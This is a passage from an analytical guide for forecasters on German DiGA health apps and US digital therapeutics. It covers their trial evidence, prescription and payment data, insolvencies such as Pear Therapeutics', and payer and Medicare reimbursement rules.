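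Makers with early proof asked for slightly more in the first year, 564 euros on average against 539, but some of the highest opening prices were for apps without proof. The multiple sclerosis app levidex entered provisionally at 2,077 euros and now costs 248, although the first price covered a longer licence.

### Proof and use

Patients redeemed about 695,000 codes in 2025. These were the ten most dispensed apps, according to GKV-Spitzenverband:

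| App | Main use | Proof at entry? | Codes in 2025 | Share of all codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oviva Direkt | Obesity | No | 306,700 | 44.1% |
| Vivira | Back pain | No | 41,100 | 5.9% |
| Kalmeda | Tinnitus | No | 31,000 | 4.5% |
| NeuroNation | Mild cognitive impairment | No | 25,600 | 3.7% |
| zanadio | Obesity | No | 25,300 | 3.6% |
| deprexis | Depression | Yes | 22,600 | 3.2% |
| Endo-App | Endometriosis | No | 20,900 | 3.0% |
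| somnio | Insomnia | Yes | 17,800 | 2.6% |
| companion patella | Knee pain | No | 17,800 | 2.6% |
| HelloBetter Stress | Stress and burnout | Yes | 13,700 | 2.0% |

Three of the top ten apps had proof at entry. Of the 65 apps on the register at some point in 2025, 14 had it, so ten chosen at random would include about two. The rate was 30% in the top ten and 20% among the other 55, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. That ratio rests on only three top-ten apps with proof, so the true value could easily be 1, meaning no association.

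Proof of benefit was only loosely connected to use. HelloBetter Diabetes entered the register with proof of benefit in December 2021, and patients redeemed about 1,200 codes for it over the next four years. Patients redeemed 12,100 codes for Orthopy, an app for knee injuries, in a little over two years, but its manufacturer never proved a benefit and BfArM deleted it from the register in 2025.

One explanation is that some conditions are more common than others, or have fewer apps competing for the same patients. The two tinnitus apps account for 9% of all codes since 2020, while mental illness has had 35 apps, which share 27%. To remove that difference, the table below compares apps for the same condition, using GKV-Spitzenverband's figures for the average number of codes per day since each app entered the register.

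| Condition | App with proof at entry | Codes per day | App that entered provisionally | Codes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | somnio (2020) | 36 | HelloBetter Schlafen (2022) | 9 |
| Panic disorder | HelloBetter Panik (2022) | 13 | Mindable Panik (2021) | 4 |
| Back pain | Kaia Rücken (2023) | 14 | Vivira (2020) | 70 |
| ADHD | attexis (August 2025) | 14 | ORIKO (July 2025) | 35 |

Apps with early proof attracted more codes than their rivals for insomnia and panic disorder, but fewer for back pain and ADHD. Somnio and Vivira each had a head start of more than two years, which may matter more than their evidence. The ADHD pair is the cleanest comparison because the two apps entered within a month of each other and their users are the same age on average. In that pair, the app still on trial attracted two and a half times as many codes as the other. Four pairs are too few to be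 conclusive, and several of these conditions have other apps too, but the results give no reason to raise the ratio above 1.5.

How common obesity is doesn't explain Oviva Direkt's number of codes either. Zanadio also treats obesity, entered a year earlier, started provisionally too and costs almost the same (218 euros against 221), yet Oviva Direkt had 12 times as many codes in 2025. Its total rose from 126,000 to 307,000 between 2024 and 2025, accounting for two-thirds of the whole market's growth. Diabetes is common too, but the six metabolic apps besides these two, most of them for diabetes, had only about 16,000 codes between them since 2020.

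GKV-Spitzenverband blames marketing. Drug companies may not advertise prescription medicines to the German public, but makers of DiGA may advertise their apps. Some post patients' success stories on social media, and some work with telemedicine platforms to offer what the insurers call prescription services. The patient fills in a short questionnaire and has a video call with an unfamiliar doctor, who issues a certificate that the patient sends to the insurer for approval. Other makers send the patient's own doctor a letter with a certificate already filled in. The Higher Regional Court of Brandenburg ruled in November 2025 that such letters can count as advertising, though the ruling isn't final.

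The medical technology association BVMed replied that the insurers had lumped all makers together without showing how common the questionable practices are. It also defended telemedicine as a sensible route to care that insurers use themselves. The figures partly support BVMed's objection. Insurers directly approved 20% of Oviva Direkt's codes in 2025, compared with 13% for all apps. Doctors prescribed the other 80%, about 246,000 codes, which is more than ten times as many as they prescribed for zanadio. The certificate route can't explain that gap, but advertising might, if it leads patients to ask their family doctor for the app by name.

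That would fit the account by Brecher and colleagues, who describe lack of knowledge as perhaps the biggest barrier because many doctors don't know which apps exist or whom they suit. In a survey of about 5,000 people in late 2025, cited by Meskendahl and Bachmann, only 27% had heard of DiGA. An app that people have heard of therefore has a large advantage, which its maker can buy without running a better trial.

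Redeemed codes are a limited measure of use because they show only that a patient started using an app, and one person can redeem several. About 17% of users get a second prescription. According to a Deloitte survey that Meskendahl and Bachmann cite, the share of users who kept using their app to the end of the prescription rose from 58% in 2023 to 75% in 2025.

### Insolvent makers

By the end of 2025, GKV-Spitzenverband knew of nine makers that had filed for insolvency, some of which then left the DiGA market. It doesn't group them by the evidence they had at entry, so its data can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for solvency.

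The payment rules suggest how late proof could endanger a company. Cara Care, an app for irritable bowel syndrome, was on trial for 23 months at a price of up to 718 euros, and its negotiated price is 248. The maker could therefore owe insurers up to 470 euros for every code that patients redeemed after the first year. A failed trial is worse, because the maker keeps only what insurers spent in the first year. Insurers spent about 5.9 million euros on orthopy, 2.1 million of it in the first year, so the maker has to repay the other 3.8 million or so. A maker with proof at entry can negotiate during its first year and should build up much less debt.

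High sales worsen this problem because each code sold during a long trial adds to the possible refund. If a provisional app is selling well, a forecaster would want to check whether its maker has set money aside for refunds. The GKV-Spitzenverband thinks few makers lower their price in time, and estimates that more than 25 million euros in refunds for deleted apps are at risk.

Permanent listing removes that danger but doesn't guarantee an income. HelloBetter Diabetes has brought in about 300,000 euros in four years, which would not support a company on its own. In October 2026, Pharma Deutschland's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) stärken statt ausbremsen* cited a survey by the digital industry association Bitkom as a sign of economic pressure on makers. Pharma Deutschland, a trade association, was campaigning for reliable payment at the time.

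### The quality of the approval studies

Every permanently listed app has at least one randomised trial in which patients with the app did better than patients without it. On the six-level efficacy scale, most of these trials count as level 5, which hardly any American AI device reaches. But BfArM requires a positive result for permanent listing, so a positive trial doesn't distinguish one permanently listed app from another. The listing also doesn't record how large the benefit is. Unlike makers of new drugs in Germany, app makers don't have to show how much benefit their product adds over the appropriate alternative treatment.

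Sippli, Deckert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 published studies of 21 digital interventions for *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Broich's foreword to Meskendahl and Bachmann's report, the reviewers concluded that the studies differ considerably in design, endpoints and length, and that readers should examine the reported effects critically for bias.

Much of the worry about bias concerns blinding. Participants know whether they received the app, and in most of these trials they also rate their own pain, mood or quality of life. Someone who has spent three months on a depression course may report feeling better partly because they expected to, while someone who got only usual care may be disappointed and report feeling worse. Under RoB 2, the standard checklist for randomised trials, the combination of unblinded participants and self-rated outcomes can be enough for a rating of high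 risk of bias.

Meskendahl and Bachmann answer that blinding is rarely possible. A sham app either has so little content that patients recognize it as a sham, or it contains exercises that help them, which hides the real app's effect. They add that several meta-analyses of psychotherapy ignore blinding for the same reason, and that nobody can measure pain without asking the patient. These points are fair to the makers, but the lack of blinding inflates expectations and biases the results just as much when blinding was impossible.

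BfArM is stricter about patients who drop out, a common problem with apps. The main analysis must include everyone who was randomised, and makers must fill in missing results cautiously, for example by assuming that people who stopped using the app fared like the comparison group afterwards. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that a permanently listed app's result doesn't depend on counting only its keenest users, though it remains unclear how much of the effect comes from patients' expectations.

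Evidence from everyday care can't resolve that question either. In a German register of rheumatology patients, which Broich mentions in the foreword, 51% of DiGA users reported that their symptoms had improved. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have improved anyway.

### What the 16 deletions mean

GKV-Spitzenverband writes that 16 apps had to leave the register because they could not demonstrate a benefit. BVMed asked it to delete or reword that passage. In BVMed's view, some of BfArM's requirements are opaque or very high, doctors' practices are too busy to serve as trial sites, and 12 months may be too short to produce solid proof.

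Makers requested four of the ten deletions that had happened by April 2025, according to the regulator's figures reported by Broich. A maker might withdraw an app because its trial had failed, it couldn't recruit enough patients, or nobody was prescribing the app. My Dose Coach, a diabetes app, left the register within a year with almost no redeemed codes, so its deletion is better evidence about demand than about whether the app works.

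The insurers are right that none of the 16 deleted apps proved a benefit, but that doesn't mean all 16 were useless. The reason for a deletion doesn't matter in forecasts about listing, but a deletion should count against an app less than a published trial that found no effect when the forecast is about benefit.

The two sides also draw opposite lessons from the trial period. Meskendahl and Bachmann call the preliminary studies "a very robust indicator" of later success. That overstates a rate of about 70%, since nearly a third of the apps BfArM considered promising did not succeed. GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish provisional listing because insurers pay for unproven products. It puts the first-year payments for the 16 deleted apps, which insurers can't reclaim, at 7.5 million euros, about 2% of the 401 million spent on all DiGA since 2020. But 34 of the 48 permanent apps began with a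 provisional listing, including the seven in the 2025 top ten that had no proof at entry. Without it, some of them would presumably have joined the register later, and some might never have done so.

An app can be listed even when its benefit is unproven and its maker is insolvent, as the case of sinCephalea shows. The app, which is meant to prevent migraines, entered the register provisionally in October 2022 at 690 euros. After 24 months BfArM concluded that the maker hadn't proved a benefit and deleted the app. The dispute went to the social courts, and an emergency order put the app back on the register, still provisionally and at the maker's price. Insolvency proceedings against the maker opened in early February 2025, while the lawsuit was running. On 22 January 2026 BfArM deleted the app again, after a decision by the State Social Court of Schleswig-Holstein. GKV-Spitzenverband estimates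 the insurers' possible claims at more than 10 million euros and expects to recover little of it.

At the end of 2025, sinCephalea was still listed, more than three years after it entered the register and almost a year after its maker became insolvent. A forecaster who predicted deletion by the legal deadline would have judged the evidence correctly but been wrong about when the app would leave the register. Counting it as a failure raises the number of deletions to 17 and gives every app that entered from 2020 to 2023 an outcome, with 34 successes and 14 failures.

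### The 2026 rules on results and pay

Until now the register has shown who started using an app but not what happened next. An amended ordinance that took effect on 1 February 2026 should change this. The law firm Covington (2026) describes three kinds of data that makers of permanent apps must collect:

- how long and how often patients use the app, and how many stop
- how satisfied patients are, from a standard questionnaire
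- how patients rate their own health, also from a standard questionnaire

Collection began with the third quarter of 2026, and the first data are due by 15 April 2027. BfArM will publish an app's results once its maker has reported usage for at least 200 patients in a quarter. HelloBetter Diabetes averages about 75 codes a quarter and might never reach that number, so the published figures will over-represent popular apps.

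Since January 2026, the law has also required at least 20% of the payment for an app to depend on performance, which is about 45 euros per code at the average negotiated price. Makers and insurers have to renegotiate existing agreements that lack a performance component, even though the new data won't exist until 2027.

GKV-Spitzenverband and the makers' associations, which usually disagree, both dislike the scheme and expect it to add bureaucracy without producing useful knowledge. Meskendahl and Bachmann object that minutes of use are a poor measure of whether an app has achieved its purpose. The objection is fair, since a patient may stop using an insomnia course because they now sleep well. The questionnaires are voluntary and have no comparison group, so they can't establish benefit. But the usage data will be valuable to forecasters. From 2027 they should be able to check whether apps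 with stronger trials keep their patients longer, which they can't tell from redeemed codes.

The rules may change again before then. In August 2026 a large group of statutory insurers demanded an end to free pricing and stricter proof of benefit (AOK-Bundesverband, *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*, 2026). It also wants to scrap the current trial-period rule and make patients pay part of the cost (APOTHEKE ADHOC, *AOK fordert Verbot von Rezeptservices*). By October a digital industry association was warning of new price discounts (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen*, 2026), and a new digital health bill had a hearing that month (Pharma Deutschland, *Digitalgesetz schafft wichtige Grundlagen für eine bessere Gesundheitsversorgung*, 2026). The 70% base rate for provisional apps comes from the rules in force up to 2025, so a forecaster should check that the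 trial route still exists in the same form before using that rate.

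## Cleared digital therapeutics that failed commercially

The United States has no equivalent of the German rule that insurers must pay for a listed app, and several American makers of cleared digital therapeutics have collapsed. A common explanation is that the evidence was good and the insurers wouldn't pay. To check it, a forecaster can ask the same six questions about each product:

1. What did the main trial measure, and what did the comparison group get?
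2. What did the FDA accept as proof?
3. Who was supposed to pay?
4. How many prescriptions did doctors write, how many did patients fill, and how many did anyone pay for?
5. How much cash did the maker have left, and how fast was it spending it?
6. What happened to the product afterwards?

Pear Therapeutics is the best company to start with because it was publicly traded and reported figures that private companies keep to themselves.

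### Pear's three products and their trials

Pear's first product was reSET, an app for people addicted to alcohol, cocaine, cannabis or stimulants. The FDA granted its De Novo request in September 2017, 16 months after receiving it, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN160018*. The supporting trial tested an older computer program, the Therapeutic Education System. Campbell and colleagues assigned 507 patients at American addiction clinics either to usual treatment or to treatment in which the program replaced about two hours of counselling a week. The odds of abstinence were 1.62 times as high with the program, and the dropout rate was 28% lower, according to a summary in *Online Intervention as Strategy to Reach Men*. Patients completed an average of 37 of the 62 modules.

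The FDA excluded the patients whose main problem was opioids and analyzed the other 399. Of those given the program, 40% were abstinent in the last four weeks of treatment, compared with 18% of those without it.

Pear sold a slightly different product from the one tested in the trial. Trial patients used a desktop version and could win prizes for clean urine tests and finished modules, while the comparison group got no prizes. Pear's customers got a phone app with similar lessons. The trial couldn't show whether people would complete the lessons on their own phones, or how much of the benefit came from the prizes. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for reSET* also requires a warning that the app is not a standalone therapy, so a clinic still had to provide the rest of the treatment.

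The second product, reSET-O, was for people taking buprenorphine for opioid addiction. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route in December 2018. In its main trial, by Christensen and colleagues, all 170 patients received buprenorphine and rewards for clean tests, and one group also used a computer program. This was a fairer test of the software, but the results were worse. The program made no significant difference to days of continuous abstinence, the main outcome, although fewer of the patients who used it dropped out (20% against 36%). The FDA acknowledged that the trial hadn't shown a reduction in drug use, and cleared the app as a way of keeping patients in treatment.

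Somryst, an insomnia course cleared in March 2020, had the strongest evidence of the three. Researchers had tested its web-based predecessor in two randomised trials, one with 303 adults and one with 1,149. The comparison groups got an online program with health information but no therapy. Insomnia improved more with the course in both trials, and the advantage lasted a year in the smaller one.

Pear's attempt at a schizophrenia app shows why a trial's comparison group matters. *Pear Therapeutics’ Failure* (Tai, Goh and colleagues, 2023), a teaching case from Stanford's business school, describes a trial in which 112 people used either the app or a placebo app. The two groups did not differ on any measure. Neither addiction trial had a placebo app, so neither could rule out that the attention and novelty of a new program accounted for some of the effect.

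### From prescription to payment

Pear earned money only when a doctor wrote a prescription, the patient filled it and someone paid for it. It reported more than 14,000 prescriptions in 2021, and patients filled about 51% of them. For the second and third quarters of 2022, it also reported the share of filled prescriptions that were paid for (Pear Therapeutics, 2022a, 2022b). The approximate counts below come from applying these percentages to the number of prescriptions.

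| | April–June 2022 | July–September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions written | 11,000 | 11,400 |
| Filled | 6,200 (56%) | 6,800 (60%) |
| Paid for | 2,800 (45% of those filled) | 3,400 (49% of those filled) |
| Average price when paid | $1,323 | $1,345 |
| Total revenue | $3.3 million | $4.1 million |

In the better of the two quarters, about 29% of prescriptions brought in money. About half of the filled prescriptions were never paid for, so patients could get the app without coverage. Insurers' refusals therefore can't fully explain why 40% of prescriptions were never filled.

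Most of Pear's revenue came from contracts with state Medicaid programs, which insure people on low incomes. MedTech Dive reported that Pear was talking to more than 30 Medicaid organisations in the summer of 2022, and that its chief executive, Corey McCann, admitted they were moving more slowly than Pear would like. Public money for the opioid crisis also helped, including a federal grant that paid for reSET-O at a treatment provider in Tampa.

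Full payment would not have covered Pear's costs, which came to $30.7 million in the third quarter of 2022. If insurers had paid the average price for every filled prescription, revenue would have been about $9 million. If patients had also filled every prescription that doctors wrote, it would have been about $15 million, still less than the $20 million that Pear spent on everything except research. To cover all its costs at that price, Pear needed nearly 23,000 paid prescriptions a quarter, about seven times as many as it had.

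Better coverage would probably have led doctors to prescribe more, but Pear was already spending heavily to win prescriptions. It spent $17.8 million on selling and administration that quarter, or about $1,560 for each prescription written. That was more than it received for a paid prescription.

### Bankruptcy and the sale

At the end of September 2022, Pear had $84 million in cash and short-term investments, after losing $26.6 million from operations in three months. At that rate, the money would last until about the middle of 2023. Pear published the figures on 14 November, and this calculation would have been a better guide to its solvency than anything in the trials.

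The company's own forecast was much worse. In the same announcement, Pear confirmed that it expected revenue of $14–16 million for 2022 and $27–37 million for 2023. Revenue for 2022 came to $12.7 million, according to the annual report that Tai and colleagues quote. Pear had earned $10.1 million of that by the end of September, so the last quarter brought in only about $2.6 million, over a third less than the quarter before.

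Pear withdrew its forecasts in March 2023 and filed for bankruptcy in April. It had raised about $443 million from investors over its lifetime, and its merger with a listed shell company in 2021 had valued it at $1.6 billion. Rychlewski (2023) reported that the auction in May brought in $6.05 million, against debts of $32 million. Hagen, in *Pear Therapeutics assets sold for $6M at auction after bankruptcy*, lists four buyers:

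- Nox Health, a sleep company, paid $3.9 million for Somryst.
- Harvest Bio paid $2.03 million for reSET, reSET-O, most of the unfinished products, the trademarks and the online platform for delivering prescriptions.
- Click Therapeutics, another maker of digital therapeutics, paid $70,000 for the patents on Pear's software platform.
- Welt paid $50,000 for a migraine program.

PursueCare, which treats addiction by telehealth, has since taken over reSET and reSET-O. The addiction apps became part of a clinic's service, which suits products that the FDA never meant to be used alone. Pear became insolvent and closed, but its three products found new owners, so a forecast that reSET would disappear would have been wrong.

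Payment for Pear's products seems to have depended more on the urgency of the condition than on the quality of the trials. Somryst had the best trials and fetched nearly two-thirds of the money at auction, but the addiction apps had brought in most of Pear's revenue. Tai and colleagues report that Somryst had made even less headway with insurers than the addiction apps had, and that Pear offered it to consumers for about $899. Insurers had cheaper options for insomnia, including generic sleeping pills and rival courses, while states had an opioid emergency and money to spend on it.

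### Akili, Better Therapeutics, Proteus and Woebot

Akili's EndeavorRx is a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The FDA granted its De Novo request in June 2020. Kollins and colleagues had 348 children play either EndeavorRx or a word game for four weeks. The children who played EndeavorRx improved more on a computerised attention test, the trial's main outcome, but parents' ratings of symptoms improved about equally in both groups. The FDA accepted the attention test as sufficient. An insurer could still reasonably ask what a better score was worth when parents reported about as much improvement with the word game.

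Few insurers covered Akili's game, and the company's 2022 revenue was about $0.3 million. In June 2023 it launched EndeavorOTC, a version for adults that needed no prescription. Tai and colleagues list in-app purchases from $24.99 to $129.99, far below the price of Pear's products. A pandemic policy on psychiatric software allowed Akili to sell the adult version before the FDA had cleared it. The company still lost most of its value. It was worth about $1 billion when it went public in 2022, and Virtual Therapeutics bought it in 2024 for about $34 million.

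Better Therapeutics' failure is the hardest of these to attribute to weak evidence. Its app, AspyreRx, delivers behavioural therapy to people with type 2 diabetes. Hsia and colleagues tested it in 668 adults against a control app that contained no therapy. The outcome was HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose that doctors and insurers already use to judge diabetes drugs. After 90 days, HbA1c was 0.39 percentage points lower with AspyreRx than with the control app. The effect was real but modest, since metformin, the usual first drug, lowers HbA1c by about one percentage point.

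The FDA granted the De Novo request in July 2023. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for BT-001*, the app's name during development, describes the benefit as "limited" and "secondary", and states that the app should not replace diet, exercise or medication. Eight months after the FDA's decision, Better Therapeutics dismissed its staff and began to wind down. The company had hardly any time to win coverage and lacked the money to survive the wait between clearance and payment, so its failure shows little about how insurers would have judged the trial. Click Therapeutics later bought the app.

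Proteus Digital Health made a sensor that fit inside a pill and recorded when a patient swallowed it. The sensor monitored a treatment rather than delivering one, so it wasn't strictly a digital therapeutic. In 2017 the FDA approved it in combination with the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. According to the label, the system had not been shown to improve patients' adherence. The FDA had accepted evidence that the sensor worked (levels 1 and 2 on the six-level efficacy scale), but payers wanted to know whether patients took more of their medicine and stayed well. Cheap generic aripiprazole was already available. Proteus, once valued at $1.5 billion, filed for bankruptcy in June 2020, and its partner Otsuka bought the assets for $15 million.

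Woebot's chatbot for depression and anxiety never had FDA clearance, although the company is often listed with these others. Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared the chatbot with an e-book about depression in a two-week trial of 70 students. Symptoms of depression fell more with the chatbot, but anxiety didn't differ between the groups. The company shut the app down in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation, particularly for newer language models. The app therefore wasn't a cleared product that failed, but the FDA's standards may have caused its closure.

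### The payers' case

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a non-profit that assesses whether treatments are worth their price, published the fullest statement of the payers' side. *Digital Health Technologies as an Adjunct to Medication Assisted Therapy* (Tice, Whittington and colleagues, 2020) reviewed reSET-O and two other apps for opioid addiction. Insurers didn't fund the review, though some contribute to ICER's other work.

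Their first objection was that the evidence concerned a different product. When they wrote their draft, they found no published trial, cohort study or case series of any of the three apps. Two studies of reSET-O then appeared, both without a comparison group. The computer program in Christensen's trial ran in a clinic, and nobody had checked whether moving it to a phone at home would increase or reduce use.

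Tice and colleagues also objected to what the trial had measured. It had missed its main outcome, so they treated the lower dropout rate as a hypothesis for another trial to test. Retention in treatment is a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for the results patients care about, such as a job, a home or fewer hospital visits. Staying in treatment for six months or more is associated with such results, but the trial lasted 12 weeks. A separate study of the same program followed patients for a year, and the dropout rate was 38.8% in both groups.

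The cost calculation shows how much depended on this surrogate. Tice and colleagues estimated costs and health over five years for patients with and without reSET-O:

- The app cost $1,219 after discounts and raised total health spending by $774 per patient, because better retention avoided some other costs.
- It added 0.08 years on medication, or about one month.
- It added 0.0064 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which is equivalent to a little over two days in full health.
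- Dividing the extra cost by the extra health gives about $121,500 per QALY. American assessors often use thresholds between $50,000 and $150,000.

This result is more favourable to Pear than the usual account of the review suggests. At its discounted price, reSET-O cost less than $150,000 per QALY, the highest of the common thresholds. But the model assumed that patients whom the app had kept in treatment at 12 weeks were no more likely than others to leave afterwards. It also used an odds ratio for retention of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.60. The cost exceeded the $150,000 threshold if the true ratio was 2.0 or less, and it did so in nearly 40% of the simulations.

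An independent panel voted 10 to 3 that the evidence was inadequate to show a net health benefit from adding reSET-O to standard care. Eight members rated its long-term value for money as low, five as intermediate and none as high. Tai and colleagues reproduce a guideline in which a North Carolina Medicaid plan quotes the finding from ICER's report and adds that few studies had tested reSET-O outside a clinic.

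A more recent assessment of related services gives insurers little reason to change their minds. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital products for health plans and other buyers, published *Virtual Opioid Use Disorder Solutions* in 2025. According to pharmaphorum's *PHTI delivers its verdict on DHTs for opioid use disorder*, patients using these services stayed in treatment about 13 days longer over six months than patients in usual care. PHTI found no evidence that the services brought more people into treatment, and thought they might raise costs. The assessment covered virtual care more broadly, so it is only indirect evidence about reSET-O.

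### The makers' reply

On the day of Pear's bankruptcy, McCann wrote that the company had shown that doctors would prescribe its products, that patients would use them, and that they improved health and saved money. "But that isn't enough," he wrote, because insurers could still refuse to pay (Fierce Biotech, *Pear pulped*).

The first two claims are reasonably well supported. Doctors wrote more than 11,000 prescriptions a quarter, and patients filled more than half of them. The evidence for the claims about health and savings is weaker. In November 2022 Pear publicised a study in which 81% of reSET patients were abstinent at 12 weeks. That figure covered 258 people who had used the app "appropriately", and there was no comparison group. People who are doing well are more likely to keep using an addiction app, so a high abstinence rate among them is expected whether or not the app works.

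Pear also reported that health costs fell by $2,059 per patient in the two years after patients started Somryst. Patients often seek treatment when they are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. A second analysis, which compared Somryst users with people taking only insomnia drugs, was better designed but not randomised.

The makers of reSET-O could answer ICER on cost-effectiveness with an analysis by Velez and colleagues. According to HMP Global Learning Network's summary, it found the product cost-effective at a threshold of $50,000. Velez also co-wrote studies that Pear presented as its own, so the analysis wasn't independent. Some clinicians sided with Pear too. The comments ICER published (2020) include a letter from a nurse in an addiction program who felt passionately about the product and thought the reviewers had overlooked important points. Clinical experience like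 this is a good reason to run a trial but can't substitute for its results.

The makers argue more convincingly that the payment system held them back. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, had no benefit category for prescription software, so better trials alone would not have persuaded it to pay. Private insurers often wait for Medicare to decide. Tai and colleagues note that coverage could take several years after clearance, even for products the FDA had designated as breakthroughs. A general billing code for prescription behavioural software existed in 2022, but it only let providers submit claims, which insurers could still reject. Somryst supports this argument, because it had two successful trials against an active comparison and still got less coverage than the addiction apps.

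The claim that the evidence was good and the payers failed therefore fits Somryst best. It is partly right for reSET, which had one sizeable successful trial, but that trial tested a different package. The claim doesn't fit reSET-O, whose trial missed its main outcome, and it is doubtful for EndeavorRx. Pear also had too few prescriptions to cover its costs, even if insurers had paid for all of them.

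### Products that stayed on sale

The table also includes products whose makers survived, or at least have not reported closing, for comparison with those of bankrupt companies. It gives the best-known published trial of each product, which isn't always the one the FDA relied on.

| Product and use | Cleared | Trial and comparison | Result | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reSET, addiction | Sept 2017 | 507 adults; usual treatment | More abstinence, fewer dropouts | Taken over by PursueCare |
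| reSET-O, opioid addiction | Dec 2018 | 170 adults; same drug and rewards, no program | Missed main outcome; fewer dropouts | Taken over by PursueCare |
| Somryst, insomnia | March 2020 | 303 and 1,149 adults; online information | Less insomnia | Sold to Nox Health |
| EndeavorRx, ADHD | June 2020 | 348 children; word game | Better attention test, similar parent ratings | Maker sold in 2024 |
| Luminopia One, lazy eye | Oct 2021 | 105 children; glasses alone | Gain of 1.8 lines on an eye chart, against 0.8 | On sale in 2025 |
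| RelieVRx, back pain | Nov 2021 | 179 adults; sham virtual reality | Pain fell by 30% or more in 66%, against 41% | On sale in 2025 |
| Regulora, irritable bowel | Nov 2021 | About 360 adults; muscle relaxation app | Missed main outcome | No withdrawal reported |
| Stanza, fibromyalgia | 2023 | 275 adults; symptom-tracking app | 71% felt better, against 22% | On sale in 2025 |
| AspyreRx, type 2 diabetes | July 2023 | 668 adults; control app | HbA1c 0.39 points lower | Sold to Click Therapeutics |
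| Rejoyn, depression | March 2024 | 386 adults; sham app | Slightly larger improvement, borderline significance | On sale in 2025 |
| SleepioRx, insomnia | Aug 2024 | 164 adults; sham program or usual care | Better sleep | On sale in 2025 |
| DaylightRx, anxiety | 2024 | 256 adults; waiting list | Less anxiety | On sale in 2025 |
| CT-132, migraine | April 2025 | 568 adults; sham app | 3.0 fewer migraine days a month, against 2.1 | Cleared; sales not confirmed |

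This list of 13 products is far from complete. Amyx and colleagues counted 45 under a broader definition. The 13 lean towards products with well-known trials or makers, and exclude older diabetes software such as BlueStar, which dates from 2010. The last column gives the latest news about each product, which may not show whether a patient could fill a prescription in December 2026.

Five of the 13 products came from Pear, Akili and Better Therapeutics. Four of those five met the main outcome of their trials, and three of those four were tested against another program rather than just usual care. Regulora missed its main outcome, but its maker has not reported withdrawing it. Trial success therefore doesn't distinguish the commercial failures from the other products on this list. The list isn't a cohort, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. Pear's three products also depended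 on the same company's finances, and four of the other products have been cleared only since 2024.

The companies' business models differ more than their trials do. Big Health, which makes SleepioRx and DaylightRx, was already selling its courses to employers and health plans in 2023 and had a partnership with the health service in Scotland. The FDA cleared its products afterwards, so its first income did not depend on prescriptions. Otsuka, which sells Rejoyn, is a large drug company and could absorb years of poor sales.

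Selling without a prescription does not guarantee profit either. DarioHealth, which sells chronic disease programs to employers and health plans, had revenue of $27.7 million in 2022, more than twice Pear's, but still lost $63.8 million. It claimed 38 published studies. Dario had raised new money and held $49.5 million in cash and securities, while Pear had $43 million in cash, enough for two quarters. It would have been hard to predict from evidence and losses alone which company would file for bankruptcy first.

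### What Medicare pays for in late 2026

Medicare introduced three billing codes for digital mental health treatment in January 2025. One covers supplying the software and getting the patient started, and the other two cover a clinician's time managing the treatment each month. The clinician's practice has to obtain the software and then bill for it. Medicare set no national price for the software, so regional contractors decide what to pay.

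The codes require FDA clearance in the device class for computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, which the FDA created when it granted reSET's De Novo request. Pear's first clearance thus helped to open a payment route, but only 21 months after the company went bankrupt. In 2026 Medicare extended the codes to cleared software for ADHD. AspyreRx would not qualify, because diabetes software belongs to another class.

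ACCESS is a larger experiment, a ten-year Medicare model that pays digital health companies for patient outcomes rather than for each service (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). It covers four clinical areas at first. In 2027 Medicare will add more conditions, including chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and help with quitting tobacco (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). Adding substance use disorder could give apps like reSET a new source of income if a participating organisation wants to use them.

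The FDA has linked a pilot called TEMPO to this model. Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* that selected devices are exempt from certain requirements before sale while their makers collect data from Medicare patients. On 22 July 2026, the FDA (2026) named Dexcom as the first participant, for a program that combines glucose monitoring with AI-generated advice. The agency plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of the four areas, or roughly 40 total. It will continue to evaluate Dexcom's program for its intended use during the pilot.

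This makes clearance less useful for predicting payment. A device in the pilot can reach paying patients before the FDA finishes judging it, somewhat like a provisional DiGA listing in Germany. Its income then depends on patients' results on the model's measures. A trial still helps predict those results, but a company also has to recruit patients and keep its costs below what Medicare pays. Dexcom, an established maker of glucose sensors, can afford to experiment, which Better Therapeutics could not.

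Payment for clinical AI more broadly is still being planned, so forecasters shouldn't count it as revenue. *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Medicare agency published a roadmap in November 2026 towards covering AI as a form of care in its own right.

No published data appear to show that the 2025 codes or ACCESS have increased the use of digital therapeutics. Pear's figures are suggestive at best. Between the second and third quarters of 2022, the share of filled prescriptions that were paid for rose by four percentage points and the number written rose by about 4%, but Pear was also signing new state contracts and promoting its products. A better test would compare the change in prescriptions after a state began paying with the change over the same period in states that hadn't. Medicare claims under the new codes could support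 a similar comparison, although they would exclude patients who pay for themselves and wouldn't show whether patients finished treatment.

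## How to check whether a cleared AI tool is used

Pear's quarterly reports gave the number of prescriptions that doctors wrote and patients filled. Most makers of clinical AI publish nothing comparable, so a forecaster has to look for evidence of use elsewhere. There are four main sources, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. Insurance claims identify the service, the date and the provider, and some show whether the insurer paid. They miss tools that have no billing code, and any use that nobody billed for.
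2. Procurement and deployment records show which hospitals signed a contract and when the software went live. They can cover tools without a billing code, but a hospital that has gone live may run the software on every scan or on hardly any.
3. Hospital surveys reach many hospitals at once, but they seldom ask about a named product or how often staff use it.
4. Vendors' counts of sites show where the software is installed, and each vendor decides what counts as a site.

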